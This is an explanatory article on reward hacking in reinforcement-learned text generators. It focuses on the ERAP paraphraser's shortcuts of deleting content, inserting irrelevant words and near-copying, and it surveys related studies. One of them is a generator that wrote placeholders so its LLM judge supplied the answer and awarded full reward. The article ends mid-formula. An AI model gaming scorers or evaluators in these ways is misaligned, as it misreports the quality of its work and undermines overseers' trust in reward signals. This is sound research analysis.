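# Shortcuts learned by text generators trained on several automatic scorers, and the hypothesis-only adversaries used against them

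## What does it mean to train a text generator against several scorers?

Conditional text generation means writing one text based on another, as in machine translation, summarization, paraphrasing and rewriting in a different style. A model for this task, called a generator, takes a source text and writes an output text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens written so far, and uses these probabilities to select the next token.

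Text generators are usually trained on source texts paired with good outputs, and training raises the probability of those outputs. For many tasks, such pairs are scarce. Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis (2020) pointed out in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that paraphrase collections are few and often limited to one domain, such as Quora questions or image captions, and that a model trained on one domain does poorly on another. Programs that grade paraphrases are easier to find. One can measure how close the output is in meaning to the source, another how much the wording differs, and neither needs a reference paraphrase. Each scorer returns a number for one quality, a weighted sum combines the numbers into a single reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to increase that reward.

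The reward only approximates the quality of a text, so a generator can learn shortcuts, which are output patterns that raise the reward without doing the task as intended. In *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*, Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022) found that their paraphrasing system, the Entailment Relation Aware Paraphraser (ERAP), had learned to get a higher score from one scorer by cutting most of a sentence or inserting an irrelevant word. To discourage this, they added an adversary, a classifier that receives only the output and lowers the reward when it can predict the scorer's result.

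### Natural language inference and ERAP's task

ERAP builds on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither.

For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected some 570,000 labelled pairs for training such classifiers. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"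 as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

Entailment has a direction. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors," but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the animals could be cows. Any two sentences therefore have two NLI labels, one for each order.

Ordinary paraphrasing systems take no account of this. Given *A young girl is looking at a woman in a costume*, such a system may drop a detail, add one or keep the meaning intact, and the user has no control over which. Sancheti and colleagues made the choice part of the input. ERAP's generator receives a source sentence together with a requested relation, and its task is to write a paraphrase that stands in that relation to the source:

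- Equivalence: source and output entail each other, so the output has the same meaning in other words.
- Forward entailment: the source entails the output but not the other way round, so the output is more general or leaves something out.
- Reverse entailment: the output entails the source but not the other way round, so the output adds something or is more specific.

In the slides for their talk, Sancheti and colleagues suggest a use for each. Legal and medical texts need equivalence, summaries can leave out detail, and stories can add it. The example outputs in this table come from the same slides.

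| Relation | NLI label, source as premise | NLI label, output as premise | Example output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | entailment | entailment | A girl, who is little, looks at a woman in a costume |
| Forward entailment | entailment | neutral | A girl is looking at a person in a costume |
| Reverse entailment | neutral | entailment | A young girl looks at a woman dressed up as a witch |

ERAP's oracle also uses the two middle columns to label the relation between a source and an output. It runs an NLI classifier twice, once with the source as premise and once with the output as premise, and looks up the resulting pair of labels. Contradiction both ways counts as contradiction, and neutral both ways counts as neutral. Every other combination, such as entailment one way and contradiction the other, counts as invalid. ERAP treats contradictory, neutral and invalid pairs alike, as sentences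 too far apart in meaning to be paraphrases.

Sancheti and colleagues built the classifier from the 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. They trained it on Bowman and colleagues' corpus and other NLI collections, plus diagnostic sets meant to make it less reliant on simple cues in vocabulary or syntax. The oracle replaces human annotators, who would have cost too much for paraphrase collections with tens of millions of pairs, but it mislabels nearly one test pair in five.

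### Three scorers and a gate

ERAP's similarity scorer is MoverScore, a measure that Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, devised for evaluating generated text. It starts from contextual embeddings, vectors that a language model computes for each word in its sentence, so that words with related meanings tend to lie close together. It then finds the cheapest way to move the words of one sentence onto the words of the other. Let Cᵢⱼ be the distance between word i of one sentence and word j of the other, and Fᵢⱼ the amount of weight that travels from i to j. The cost of the move is

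min over F of Σ Cᵢⱼ · Fᵢⱼ

where F has to move the full weight of every word, and rare words weigh more than common ones. The lower the cost, the higher the similarity. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with "A guy with a red jacket is standing on a boat" and "A man wearing a lifevest is sitting in a canoe". The two sentences have almost no content words in common, but *guy* has only a short way to travel to *man*, and *boat* to *canoe*.

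Zhao and colleagues designed MoverScore to compare a system's output with a human-written reference text. ERAP instead uses it to compare the output with the source, which slightly changes what the score means. The score is meant to drop when one text contains more or less than the other, and two of ERAP's three relations, forward and reverse entailment, require such a difference. Some loss of similarity is therefore expected for these relations even when the output is correct.

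The diversity scorer is there to discourage copying. It uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation based on how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in another:

diversity = 1 − BLEU(output, source)

A verbatim copy scores 0, and an output that shares no words with the source scores 1. Sancheti and colleagues removed standard BLEU's penalty for short texts because it would have lowered the BLEU of very short outputs and so raised their diversity scores.

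The consistency scorer returns the probability that the oracle assigns to the requested relation. If the request is forward entailment, an output scores well when the classifier is confident that the source entails the output and that the output neither entails nor contradicts the source. Sancheti and colleagues do not say how they combine the probabilities from the two runs, but multiplying them would be the natural choice.

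None of ERAP's three scorers measures grammar directly, so a clumsy or ungrammatical output loses reward only to the extent that it worsens their scores. Siddique and colleagues, whose work inspired ERAP's design, did include a fluency scorer, a classifier trained to recognise grammatically acceptable sentences.

Leaving aside the adversary, whose penalty ERAP subtracts from the consistency score, the combined score of an output is

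f = 0.4 · consistency + 0.4 · similarity + 0.2 · diversity

Sancheti and colleagues chose these weights by trying a handful of values and keeping the best. On its own, the sum would reward bad outputs. If the request is for equivalence and the generator copies the source word for word, consistency and similarity are at or near 1 and diversity is 0, which gives a score of about 0.8. An unrelated sentence could score up to 0.2 from diversity alone.

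ERAP closes these two holes with a gate that sets all the scores to zero if similarity falls below 0.3 or rises above 0.98. The limits come from Siddique and colleagues, who meant the lower one to rule out random sentences and the upper one to rule out copies. They chose both limits on Quora questions and for a different similarity measure, the cosine between two sentence embeddings. ERAP applies the same limits to MoverScore, where 0.3 may not indicate the same degree of similarity.

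Between the limits, the gate has no effect, and the weights determine how much a gain in one score offsets a loss in another. A 0.1 rise in consistency or a 0.2 rise in diversity exactly offsets a 0.1 drop in similarity.

### From a score to an update

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a small change in each parameter would change the quantity to be improved. This can't be computed directly for generated text. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains why for a generator whose reward comes from another network. If the output is an image, the generator can learn to shift its values slightly in the direction given by that network's gradient, but a word can't be shifted slightly because the vocabulary is a fixed set of separate words. A scorer like BLEU, which counts matches, has no useful gradient at all.

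REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, replaces the missing gradient with trial and error. The generator samples an output, the scorers grade it, and the update makes each sampled token more probable in proportion to the credit it receives. The algorithm needs only the numbers that the scorers return, so any program that maps a text to a number will do. The direction of the update is

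∇J ≈ Σₜ Qₜ · ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, source, relation)

Here J is the expected reward, P is the probability the generator assigned to token yₜ given the tokens before it, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters, and Qₜ is the credit for token t.

The remaining choice is how to set Qₜ. Siddique and colleagues used the simplest option, which gives every token the reward of the whole sentence. A bad word in an otherwise good sentence then gets the same reward as the words around it. ERAP uses a finer method, which Yu and colleagues had applied to text in SeqGAN. It estimates the value of an unfinished sentence by completing it several times at random and scoring the results.

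ERAP takes most of its reward calculation from *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (Gong, Bhat and colleagues, 2019), which gives the example of a generator that has written "The service is good". The scorers cannot grade "The" alone, so the generator completes it three times by sampling and produces "The service is bad", "The servants are friendly" and "The waiters are nice". These score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average, 0.4, becomes the score for "The". The same procedure then scores "The service" and each longer prefix, up to the end of the sentence.

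A word's own reward is the change it makes to this running average. If the completions of "The service" averaged 0.6, the word "service" would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The credit Qₜ adds up the word's own reward and the rewards of all later words, with a discount for each step into the future. ERAP's discount factor is 0.99, close enough to 1 that it helps to see what happens without it. The differences cancel, and what remains is

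Qₜ = f(whole sentence) − f(sentence before word t)

for every word after the first, which gets the full score of the sentence. A word therefore gains probability when the finished sentence scores better than the random completions did just before that word. Words that arrive after the gain is already secure earn little.

ERAP averages over only two completions at each position, so its estimates are noisy. The noise tends to average out over many updates, making the method precise enough to reward a specific word at a specific position. That word may be apt, or it may be irrelevant but happen to raise the oracle's probability.

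### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A generator can learn by trial and error only if some of its attempts are worth rewarding. With random parameters and a vocabulary of thousands of words, it almost never writes a sentence, let alone a paraphrase. Siddique and colleagues tested this by training their system without pre-training, and the reward stayed low and fluctuated at random. With their full procedure, the reward rose from about 0.5 to 0.77.

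Sancheti and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on ParaBank, a very large collection of English paraphrases that Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) produced by machine translation. Hu and colleagues took texts that existed in both Czech and English and used a translation model to produce new English versions of the Czech, while forbidding or requiring certain words. For *How often do earthquakes occur?*, banning "occur" produced *How often are earthquakes happening?* Banning "often" as well produced *What frequency do earthquakes happen?*, an example of the rougher paraphrases.

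ParaBank has no relation labels, so Sancheti and colleagues used the oracle to add them. It classified 73.3% of the pairs as equivalent, 8.1% as forward entailment, 7.8% as reverse entailment, and the rest as not proper paraphrases. They discarded the rest and removed enough equivalent pairs to roughly balance the three relations, which reduced some 94 million training pairs to 22 million. They then put a token naming the relation in front of each source sentence and trained the generator to reproduce the paired paraphrase. For comparison, they also pre-trained a generator on the pairs as they stood, without labels.

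Reinforcement learning came next and used a far smaller dataset. Sancheti and colleagues built it from SICK, an NLI dataset of sentence pairs that describe the same picture or video, with human labels in both directions. They turned these labels into paraphrase relations using the oracle's lookup table. For example, *a ribbon is being twirled by a girl in pink* and *a girl in pink is twirling a ribbon* are labeled as equivalent. Reversing a pair yields another, since a forward entailment becomes a reverse entailment. The training set has 1,344 pairs for equivalence and 684 each for forward and reverse entailment, and the test set has 1,386 for equivalence and 814 for each of the others.

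During this stage the generator receives a source sentence from SICK and the human-labeled relation between it and its paired sentence. The reward does not use the paired sentence. In principle the method could also run without the human labels, on single sentences with any relation attached. Sancheti and colleagues kept the labels for a fair comparison with supervised systems.

Fine-tuning uses no human paraphrases. It updates the generator's parameters according to a combined score from MoverScore, BLEU and the oracle. The oracle, which also labelled the pre-training pairs, accounts for two fifths of that score, so if it regularly overrates a certain kind of output, the generator can earn reward by producing more of it.

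## Which shortcuts does the generator learn?

To find out what each scorer contributes, Sancheti and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained generator without the adversary, first with the consistency scorer alone, then with similarity added, and then with diversity added as well. The table gives their results on the SICK test set, with all scores out of 100. BLEU measures overlap with the human paraphrase of the same source, so higher should be better. Diversity compares the output with the source, as it does in the reward. Consistency is the percentage of outputs that have the requested relation according to the oracle.

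| Scorers in the reward | BLEU | Diversity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-training only) | 17.20 | 74.25 | 65.53 |
| Consistency | 24.82 | 58.55 | 96.75 |
| Consistency and similarity | 39.78 | 42.05 | 94.72 |
| Consistency, similarity and diversity | 21.68 | 68.41 | 93.60 |
| Human paraphrases, for comparison | – | 48.58 | 81.55 |

Training with the consistency scorer alone raised consistency by 31 points, and the score stayed above 93 when the other two scorers were added. These scores are suspiciously high because the oracle accepted the generator's outputs more often than it accepts human paraphrases. It accepts only 81.55% of the human paraphrases, although every one counts as a correct answer to its request. With the adversary, the consistency score drops to 68.61.

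The outputs that Sancheti and colleagues print suggest that the generator was taking shortcuts rather than writing sentences whose relation to the source was unusually clear. The evidence above is consistent with both explanations.

### Deletion

A request for forward entailment calls for an output that says less than the source. One test sentence describes a shirtless man "escorting a horse that is pulling a carriage along a road". The human paraphrase changes "escorting" to "leading" and leaves out the road. The generator left out much more:

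- With consistency alone: *a shirtless man escorts it*
- With similarity added: *a shirtless man is escorting a horse*
- With diversity added as well: *a shirtless man escorts a horse*

An oracle that labels these outputs as forward entailment is correct, because a man who escorts a horse with a carriage does escort a horse, and the source contains more detail than that. But the outputs drop over half of the source sentence, which is too much for a slightly more general version, and "it" in the first output refers to nothing. Sancheti and colleagues set a minimum output length of five tokens, so the first output, at five words, is about as short as the system could make it.

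The similarity scorer restored the horse but not the carriage, and the diversity scorer restored even less of the content. The second output repeats the first seven words of the source exactly, so its diversity score is very low. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words, and changing "is escorting" to "escorts" leaves no four-word sequence in common with the source. This change raises the diversity score considerably without restoring any of the missing information.

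Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, saw a similar tendency in news summaries. They started with a language model that could already summarize a BBC article in one sentence, and rewarded it when an NLI classifier labeled the summary as entailed by the article. A second term in the reward penalized the model for diverging from its original version.

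In the largest model, with 11 billion parameters and a weak penalty, the share of summaries that passed the classifier rose from 63.93% to 94.66%. The average length fell from 21.69 to 17.72 tokens, and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 45.32 to 41.77. A model with 220 million parameters ended up writing summaries half as long as the references, even under a stronger penalty.

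Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose label from the classifier had changed during training, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, one early version said that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and a later one mentioned only the arrests.

For the large model, this probably wasn't much of a loss. Earlier research had found that only about a fifth of the reference summaries in this dataset follow from their articles, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details, and dropping those details is an improvement. Human raters read 100 summaries from each system and judged 78.0% salient after reinforcement learning, up from 61.6% before, and 61.0% concise, up from 35.0%. The entailment reward did make summaries less detailed as well as more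 consistent, but only the small model's summaries clearly got worse as a result.

*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Its generator, a one-billion-parameter language model, writes biology abstracts to match requests that specify eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data. It learned from real abstracts under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a system can reveal about any single text in its training data. A second language model reads each generated abstract and fills in the same eight attributes, and the reward is the fraction that match the request.

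The privacy protection had reduced this fraction from 66% to 53%. Reinforcement learning was meant to reverse some of this loss, and it did, but the generator began to write single sentences, whereas the real abstracts average about 300 tokens. When prompted for a cell-level study of fruit-fly behavior, it wrote only that the researchers had evaluated "whether larval synaptic plasticity is preserved by modulating spatial memory formation in Drosophila".

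This sentence matched all eight attributes. "Drosophila" identified the organism and implied that the study used animal replicates. "Synaptic plasticity" indicated the cellular scale. The request called for an abstract that mentioned no disease, which a text with so little content easily satisfies. Each attribute counted separately, and none concerned length, detail or style.

But MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones, fell steeply. Hu and colleagues prevented most of this fall by combining the reward with supervised training on the best of the generator's earlier outputs, while the attributes still matched about as well.

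*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortest answers. The researchers retrained five systems designed to make language models more accurate. One of these, FAITH, accepts an answer if it appears anywhere in the correct answer, which favors short answers. When asked for a biography, the FAITH model made 0.6 checkable claims per response on average, against 27.6 for the untrained model. Yet it had the highest precision of all the systems, with a web search supporting 37.4% of its claims, against 35.1% for the untrained model.

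The reward may not be the main cause here. FAITH's supervised training also uses very short answers, and Amatya and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed little after that stage.

### Insertion

Reverse entailment requires an output that says more than the source, and the generator learned to add unrelated words. Without the adversary, it turned "a man and a woman are walking through a wooded area" into *a desert man and a woman walk through a wooded area*, and a sentence about four girls doing backbends and playing outdoors into *four girls do backbends and play outside with mexico*. Sancheti and colleagues also saw outputs that ended in "and says", and report that the generator added the same adjective, such as "desert", to its outputs.

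As with deletion, the relation itself is defensible. If a desert man and a woman are walking through a wooded area, then a man and a woman are walking there, and the source doesn't say that the man is a desert man. The insertion satisfies the consistency scorer and leaves most of the sentence intact for the similarity scorer, but the resulting sentence doesn't make sense.

The human answers have flaws too. For the girls doing backbends, the reference is "four kids are doing backbends in the park", which adds the park but doesn't strictly entail the source, because the kids could be boys. Some of the disagreement between the oracle and the human paraphrases may therefore come from the labels.

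Sancheti and colleagues don't count how many outputs contained such insertions, but their consistency score sets a lower limit on how often the generator satisfied the oracle on these requests. With all three scorers, 93.60% of 3,014 outputs passed, so about 193 failed. Even if every failure had been among the 814 requests for reverse entailment, the oracle would have accepted 76% of those. The generator had clearly found a dependable way to add information, but the few printed examples aren't enough to establish how often that information was irrelevant.

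Larger language models can insert material more fluently. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give long, accurate answers. The scorer extracts the factual claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence and calculates the share of claims that are supported. To check overall quality, a separate language model compared each answer with one from the model before this training.

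| Reward | Claims with support | Number of supported claims | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison with a reference answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In the second and third rows, the answers became more accurate and more detailed but won the comparison less often. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on both precision and the number of claims padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying Wildes as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

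In the last row, Chen and colleagues added a scorer that checks whether the answer is better overall than a reference answer, which helped. But when they combined all three scorers and gave the number of claims a larger weight, the preference rate fell to 45.7%.

Amatya and colleagues later retrained this system with about a tenth of the original training. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The reward therefore favors padding, but this doesn't show that training increased the padding, because every system that wrote long answers had irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies. These percentages are probably too high. Two human annotators checked a sample, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the claims that the automatic filter had marked as irrelevant.

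A diversity scorer can have the same effect. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model rewarded for solving a mathematics problem and for producing diverse text. The correctness reward depended only on the final answer, so the model learned to give the correct answer first and then add random material, which increased its diversity without risking the correctness reward.

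When the researchers multiplied the diversity score by the similarity between the problem and the response, the model padded its responses with material superficially related to the problem. It did not do this when they used a scorer that judged the whole response.

### Copying

With similarity added to ERAP's reward, the generator reused more of the source's wording than people do. Diversity fell from 58.55 to 42.05, below the 48.58 of the human paraphrases. BLEU rose from 24.82 to 39.78, so the paraphrases would seem much better if judged by BLEU alone.

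Copying also makes the BLEU score hard to interpret. The human paraphrases in SICK are so close to their sources that returning every source unchanged gives a BLEU score of 51.42. That is higher than the score of any system Sancheti and colleagues trained, including those that learned directly from the human paraphrases. Some of the gain in BLEU may therefore have come from copying.

Copying the input satisfies the similarity scorer regardless of the requested relation, but produces hardly any paraphrasing. ERAP's gate blocks verbatim copies, though an output with one or two changed words can get past it. The diversity scorer counteracted the copying and raised diversity to 68.41, but BLEU fell to 21.68, lower than with the consistency scorer alone.

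An entailment reward could also encourage copying without a similarity scorer, because a text entails each of its own sentences. Roit and colleagues checked their summaries for this and found that the model used more of the article's vocabulary without copying whole sentences. The share of summary words that also occurred in the article rose from 68.93% to 75.03%, but a measure of the length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

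### Placeholders

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) report a generator that earned nearly full reward for output with no content. They were training a 14-billion-parameter language model to propose research ideas. Each prompt contained a question that a published paper had addressed, but not the paper's solution. Another language model, the judge, compared the proposed idea with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the methods matched and 0 otherwise.

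The generator learned to write a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which was given the question and the abstract, treated the placeholder as a gap to fill. It wrote an idea in its own reasoning, found that this idea matched the abstract well, and gave the generator a 1.

The average reward stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. This would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone who checked only the reward. Salimi and colleagues found the placeholders by reading outputs that had received full marks.

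This shortcut requires a judge that can generate text. ERAP's scorers only return numbers, so they can't supply missing content, and an empty output would have little similarity to its source. But as language models take over scoring, the generator may be able to rely on them for part of its task.

Salimi and colleagues responded by changing the judge. In the final version, two language models debate whether the idea matches the abstract and a third decides. They tested it on 177 ideas that seven experts had labeled, including some from training runs that had gone wrong. An earlier, single-model judge was right 85% of the time when it accepted an idea. The final judge was right every time it accepted one, but it recognized only 30% of the ideas that the experts considered a match. These figures and its overall accuracy of 78% imply that it accepted only about 17 ideas per run, too few to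 rule out another exploit.

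## Why does adding scorers not remove the shortcuts?

A bad output can get a high score because the scorer mistakenly detects a quality the output lacks. The scorer can also be correct but incomplete, measuring only part of what the task requires. A more accurate scorer makes fewer mistakes but can be just as incomplete, and an additional scorer helps only if it measures what the shortcut damages. ERAP's scorers have both problems, and the weighted sum of their scores lets a gain in one offset a loss in another.

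### Mistaken scorers

Sancheti and colleagues checked their oracle in three ways. The underlying NLI classifier, which labels one direction at a time, was right on 92.32% of test pairs from the datasets it was trained on. The oracle needs two correct labels per pair, and it identified the right relation for 81.55% of pairs in the SICK test set. At 92.32% accuracy in each direction, independent errors would give about 85%. They also labeled 50 random ParaBank pairs by hand and agreed with the oracle on 78%, counting contradictory, neutral and invalid pairs as one class. With only 50 pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%.

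All three figures describe text that nobody wrote to score well with the oracle. Reinforcement learning, however, trains the generator to produce high-scoring outputs, whether or not the scores are correct. An error that affects one output in a thousand hardly changes the oracle's accuracy, but if those outputs score higher than the rest, they become more common with every update. The oracle's accuracy on existing sentence pairs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the generator's later outputs.

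*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a language model trained to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a second language model decided which criteria an answer met. On answers from the untrained model, the weaker of two such graders agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of the medical criteria, close to the accuracy of ERAP's oracle.

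At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to check the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a more accurate grader, which agreed with the panel 92.1% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

### Rare errors that training makes common

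Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, planted errors in a scorer to see what a generator would do with them. They distinguish three sources of error in scorers that learn from human labels:

- Annotators systematically mislabel one group of examples.
- A feature that has nothing to do with quality happens to accompany good labels in the training data.
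- The training data contains nothing like the output, so the score it gets is arbitrary.

The test task was Sudoku, written out as text. The source was the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid, read row by row, and the output was the rest. A grid is valid if no row, column or three-by-three box contains a number twice, which a simple program can check. But the reward came from a small neural network that had learned to tell valid grids from invalid ones.

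| Flaw in the scorer's training data | Scorer's test accuracy | Average reward | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000,000 grids wrongly labeled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a number among the last nine | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first experiment, no other grid in the training data ended in 7, so the scorer learned from the mislabeled 0.05% that a final 7 meant a valid grid. It accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tested. Soon about 85% of the generator's outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference outputs. The mislabeled examples ruined the generator when they shaped its reward, but they did little harm when a generator simply imitated the grids labeled valid, including the 500 bad ones. That generator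 produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

The second scorer had learned a real rule of Sudoku, that the last nine numbers, which form the bottom row, must all differ, but it had learned little else. In the first 1,500 training steps, outputs with no repeat in that row received an average reward of 0.98, though 92.8% of them were invalid. In the third experiment, the scorer accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number.

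These are close to worst cases. Pang and colleagues designed the flaws to be easy to exploit, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest reward, not the most valid grids. Their translation experiments used real annotations and no planted errors. For Chinese to English, the scorer estimated whether professional annotators would have marked each word as an error. The annotators had marked no error on 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so an ellipsis nearly always earned a high reward. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and no higher than 21.0 after it in any run.

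In another run the generator overused "conduct". The word made up 0.01% of the words in the annotated data, and the annotators had accepted about 95% of its occurrences. The generator wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" where the reference said they had reported it. In another run it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only make the generator overuse others, perhaps less obvious ones. ERAP's repeated use of "desert" looks similar, although nobody has traced it to a pattern in the oracle's training data.

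### Incomplete scorers

Pang and colleagues also trained a system to summarize several news articles at once, using a reward from a classifier that judged whether the articles supported the summary. The classifier was 79% accurate, and its training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens. More than 90% of the resulting system's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the gap in the training data but concede that such a summary may technically follow from the articles. If it does, the classifier was right to accept it, and the reward lacked any requirement that summaries be informative.

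Sancheti and colleagues don't separate mistaken from incomplete scorers. Applying the distinction to the outputs they print is a matter of interpretation, but most cases are fairly clear:

- Deletion is mainly a case of incompleteness. The oracle is right to label the shortened sentences as forward entailment, but no scorer specifies how much detail the output should keep.
- The insertion in *a desert man and a woman* is also a case of incompleteness. The high consistency score is correct, but no scorer measures whether the added detail makes sense.
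- Endings such as "with mexico" and "and says" are harder to classify. A sentence without a clear meaning has no clearly correct NLI label, and the oracle probably saw few such sentences in training. A fluency scorer might catch these endings, but it would have less reason to object to "a desert man", which is grammatical.
- Near-copying exploits an incomplete similarity scorer. The output really is similar to the source. The diversity scorer measures what is missing, but with half the weight.
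- Changing "is escorting" to "escorts" exploits a mistake, since the diversity score greatly overstates how much the wording has changed.

Deletion and the insertion of "desert" would thus survive even if the oracle never made an error. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same limit with their stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

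A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. People can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer can go wrong. This explanation rests on correlations, and the language models on the panel may share some blind spots. But it fits ERAP well, where a request for reverse entailment rewards added information and no scorer checks whether that information is relevant.

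The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in the same terms and attributes shortcuts to three forces. "Objective compression" means that a reward reduces many qualities to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. "Optimization amplification" is the pressure of training, which moves the generator toward whichever of those outputs is easiest to produce. "Evaluator–policy co-adaptation" occurs when the scorer and generator keep adjusting to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

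Compression describes the "desert" case well because *a desert man* and a sensible addition can earn the same consistency score. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiments show amplification. Co-adaptation can't arise between ERAP's generator and its three scorers, because the scorers don't change during training. However, the survey's vocabulary blurs the practical difference between two faults in an entailment scorer. Better labels can correct its misjudgments of entailment, but they can't make it measure relevance.

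### What a weighted sum allows

Even when a scorer does register the damage, the shortcut may still be worthwhile. Let Δc, Δs and Δd be the consistency, similarity and diversity of a shortcut minus those of an honest paraphrase. If both outputs pass the similarity gate, the shortcut earns more whenever

0.4 · Δc + 0.4 · Δs + 0.2 · Δd > 0

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faithful paraphrase for forward entailment scores 0.70 for consistency, 0.70 for similarity and 0.45 for diversity, giving a weighted total of 0.65. A drastic deletion might score 0.98, 0.50 and 0.70, for a total of 0.73. The missing content lowers the similarity score, which reduces the total by 0.08, but the higher consistency and diversity scores add 0.16.

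ERAP's gate stops this only at the extremes. An output with a similarity of 0.3 passes and gets 0.12 for similarity, plus up to 0.60 from the other scorers. Its total can therefore reach 0.72, which is more than the genuine paraphrase gets in the example. When the request is for equivalence, a near-copy might score 1 for consistency, 0.97 for similarity and 0.05 for diversity, a weighted total of 0.80. A real rewording with scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 would get 0.79. The gate also sets no minimum for consistency or diversity.

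The nominal weights can also misrepresent how much each scorer influences training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) analyzes GRPO, a popular training method that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the reward is a sum of scores, the scorer whose values vary most has the most influence. ERAP uses a different algorithm, but it also sums its scores, so a similar imbalance can arise. A confident classifier's score may jump from 0.05 to 0.95 when one word changes, which moves ERAP's total by 0.36. If similarity varies only between 0.5 and 0.7, it moves the total by at most 0.08, despite having the same weight. *MO-GRPO* rescales each reward by its variance, which prevents one scorer from dominating in this way but still allows trade-offs between scorers.

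Sancheti and colleagues had anticipated one trade-off when they removed BLEU's penalty for short texts. The output *a shirtless man is escorting a horse* copies the first seven words of a fifteen-word source. Standard BLEU would multiply its perfect overlap by exp(1 − 15/7), or about 0.32, so the diversity score would be 0.68 although the text has no new words. Without the penalty, diversity is 0. Short outputs therefore no longer gain diversity just by being short, but deletion can still raise the consistency score.

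Using many more criteria doesn't solve the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on weighted rubrics and had both the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge grade the same answers to test questions. For an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. All the criteria depended on the same judge, so its mistakes could affect any of them.

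Yang and colleagues then dropped a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion offered a steady reward. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when they dropped about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they dropped none.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Another common safeguard leaves the scorers alone and limits how far training can move the generator. Pang and colleagues used it in all their experiments, maximizing the average of

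R(x, y) − β · log( P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) )

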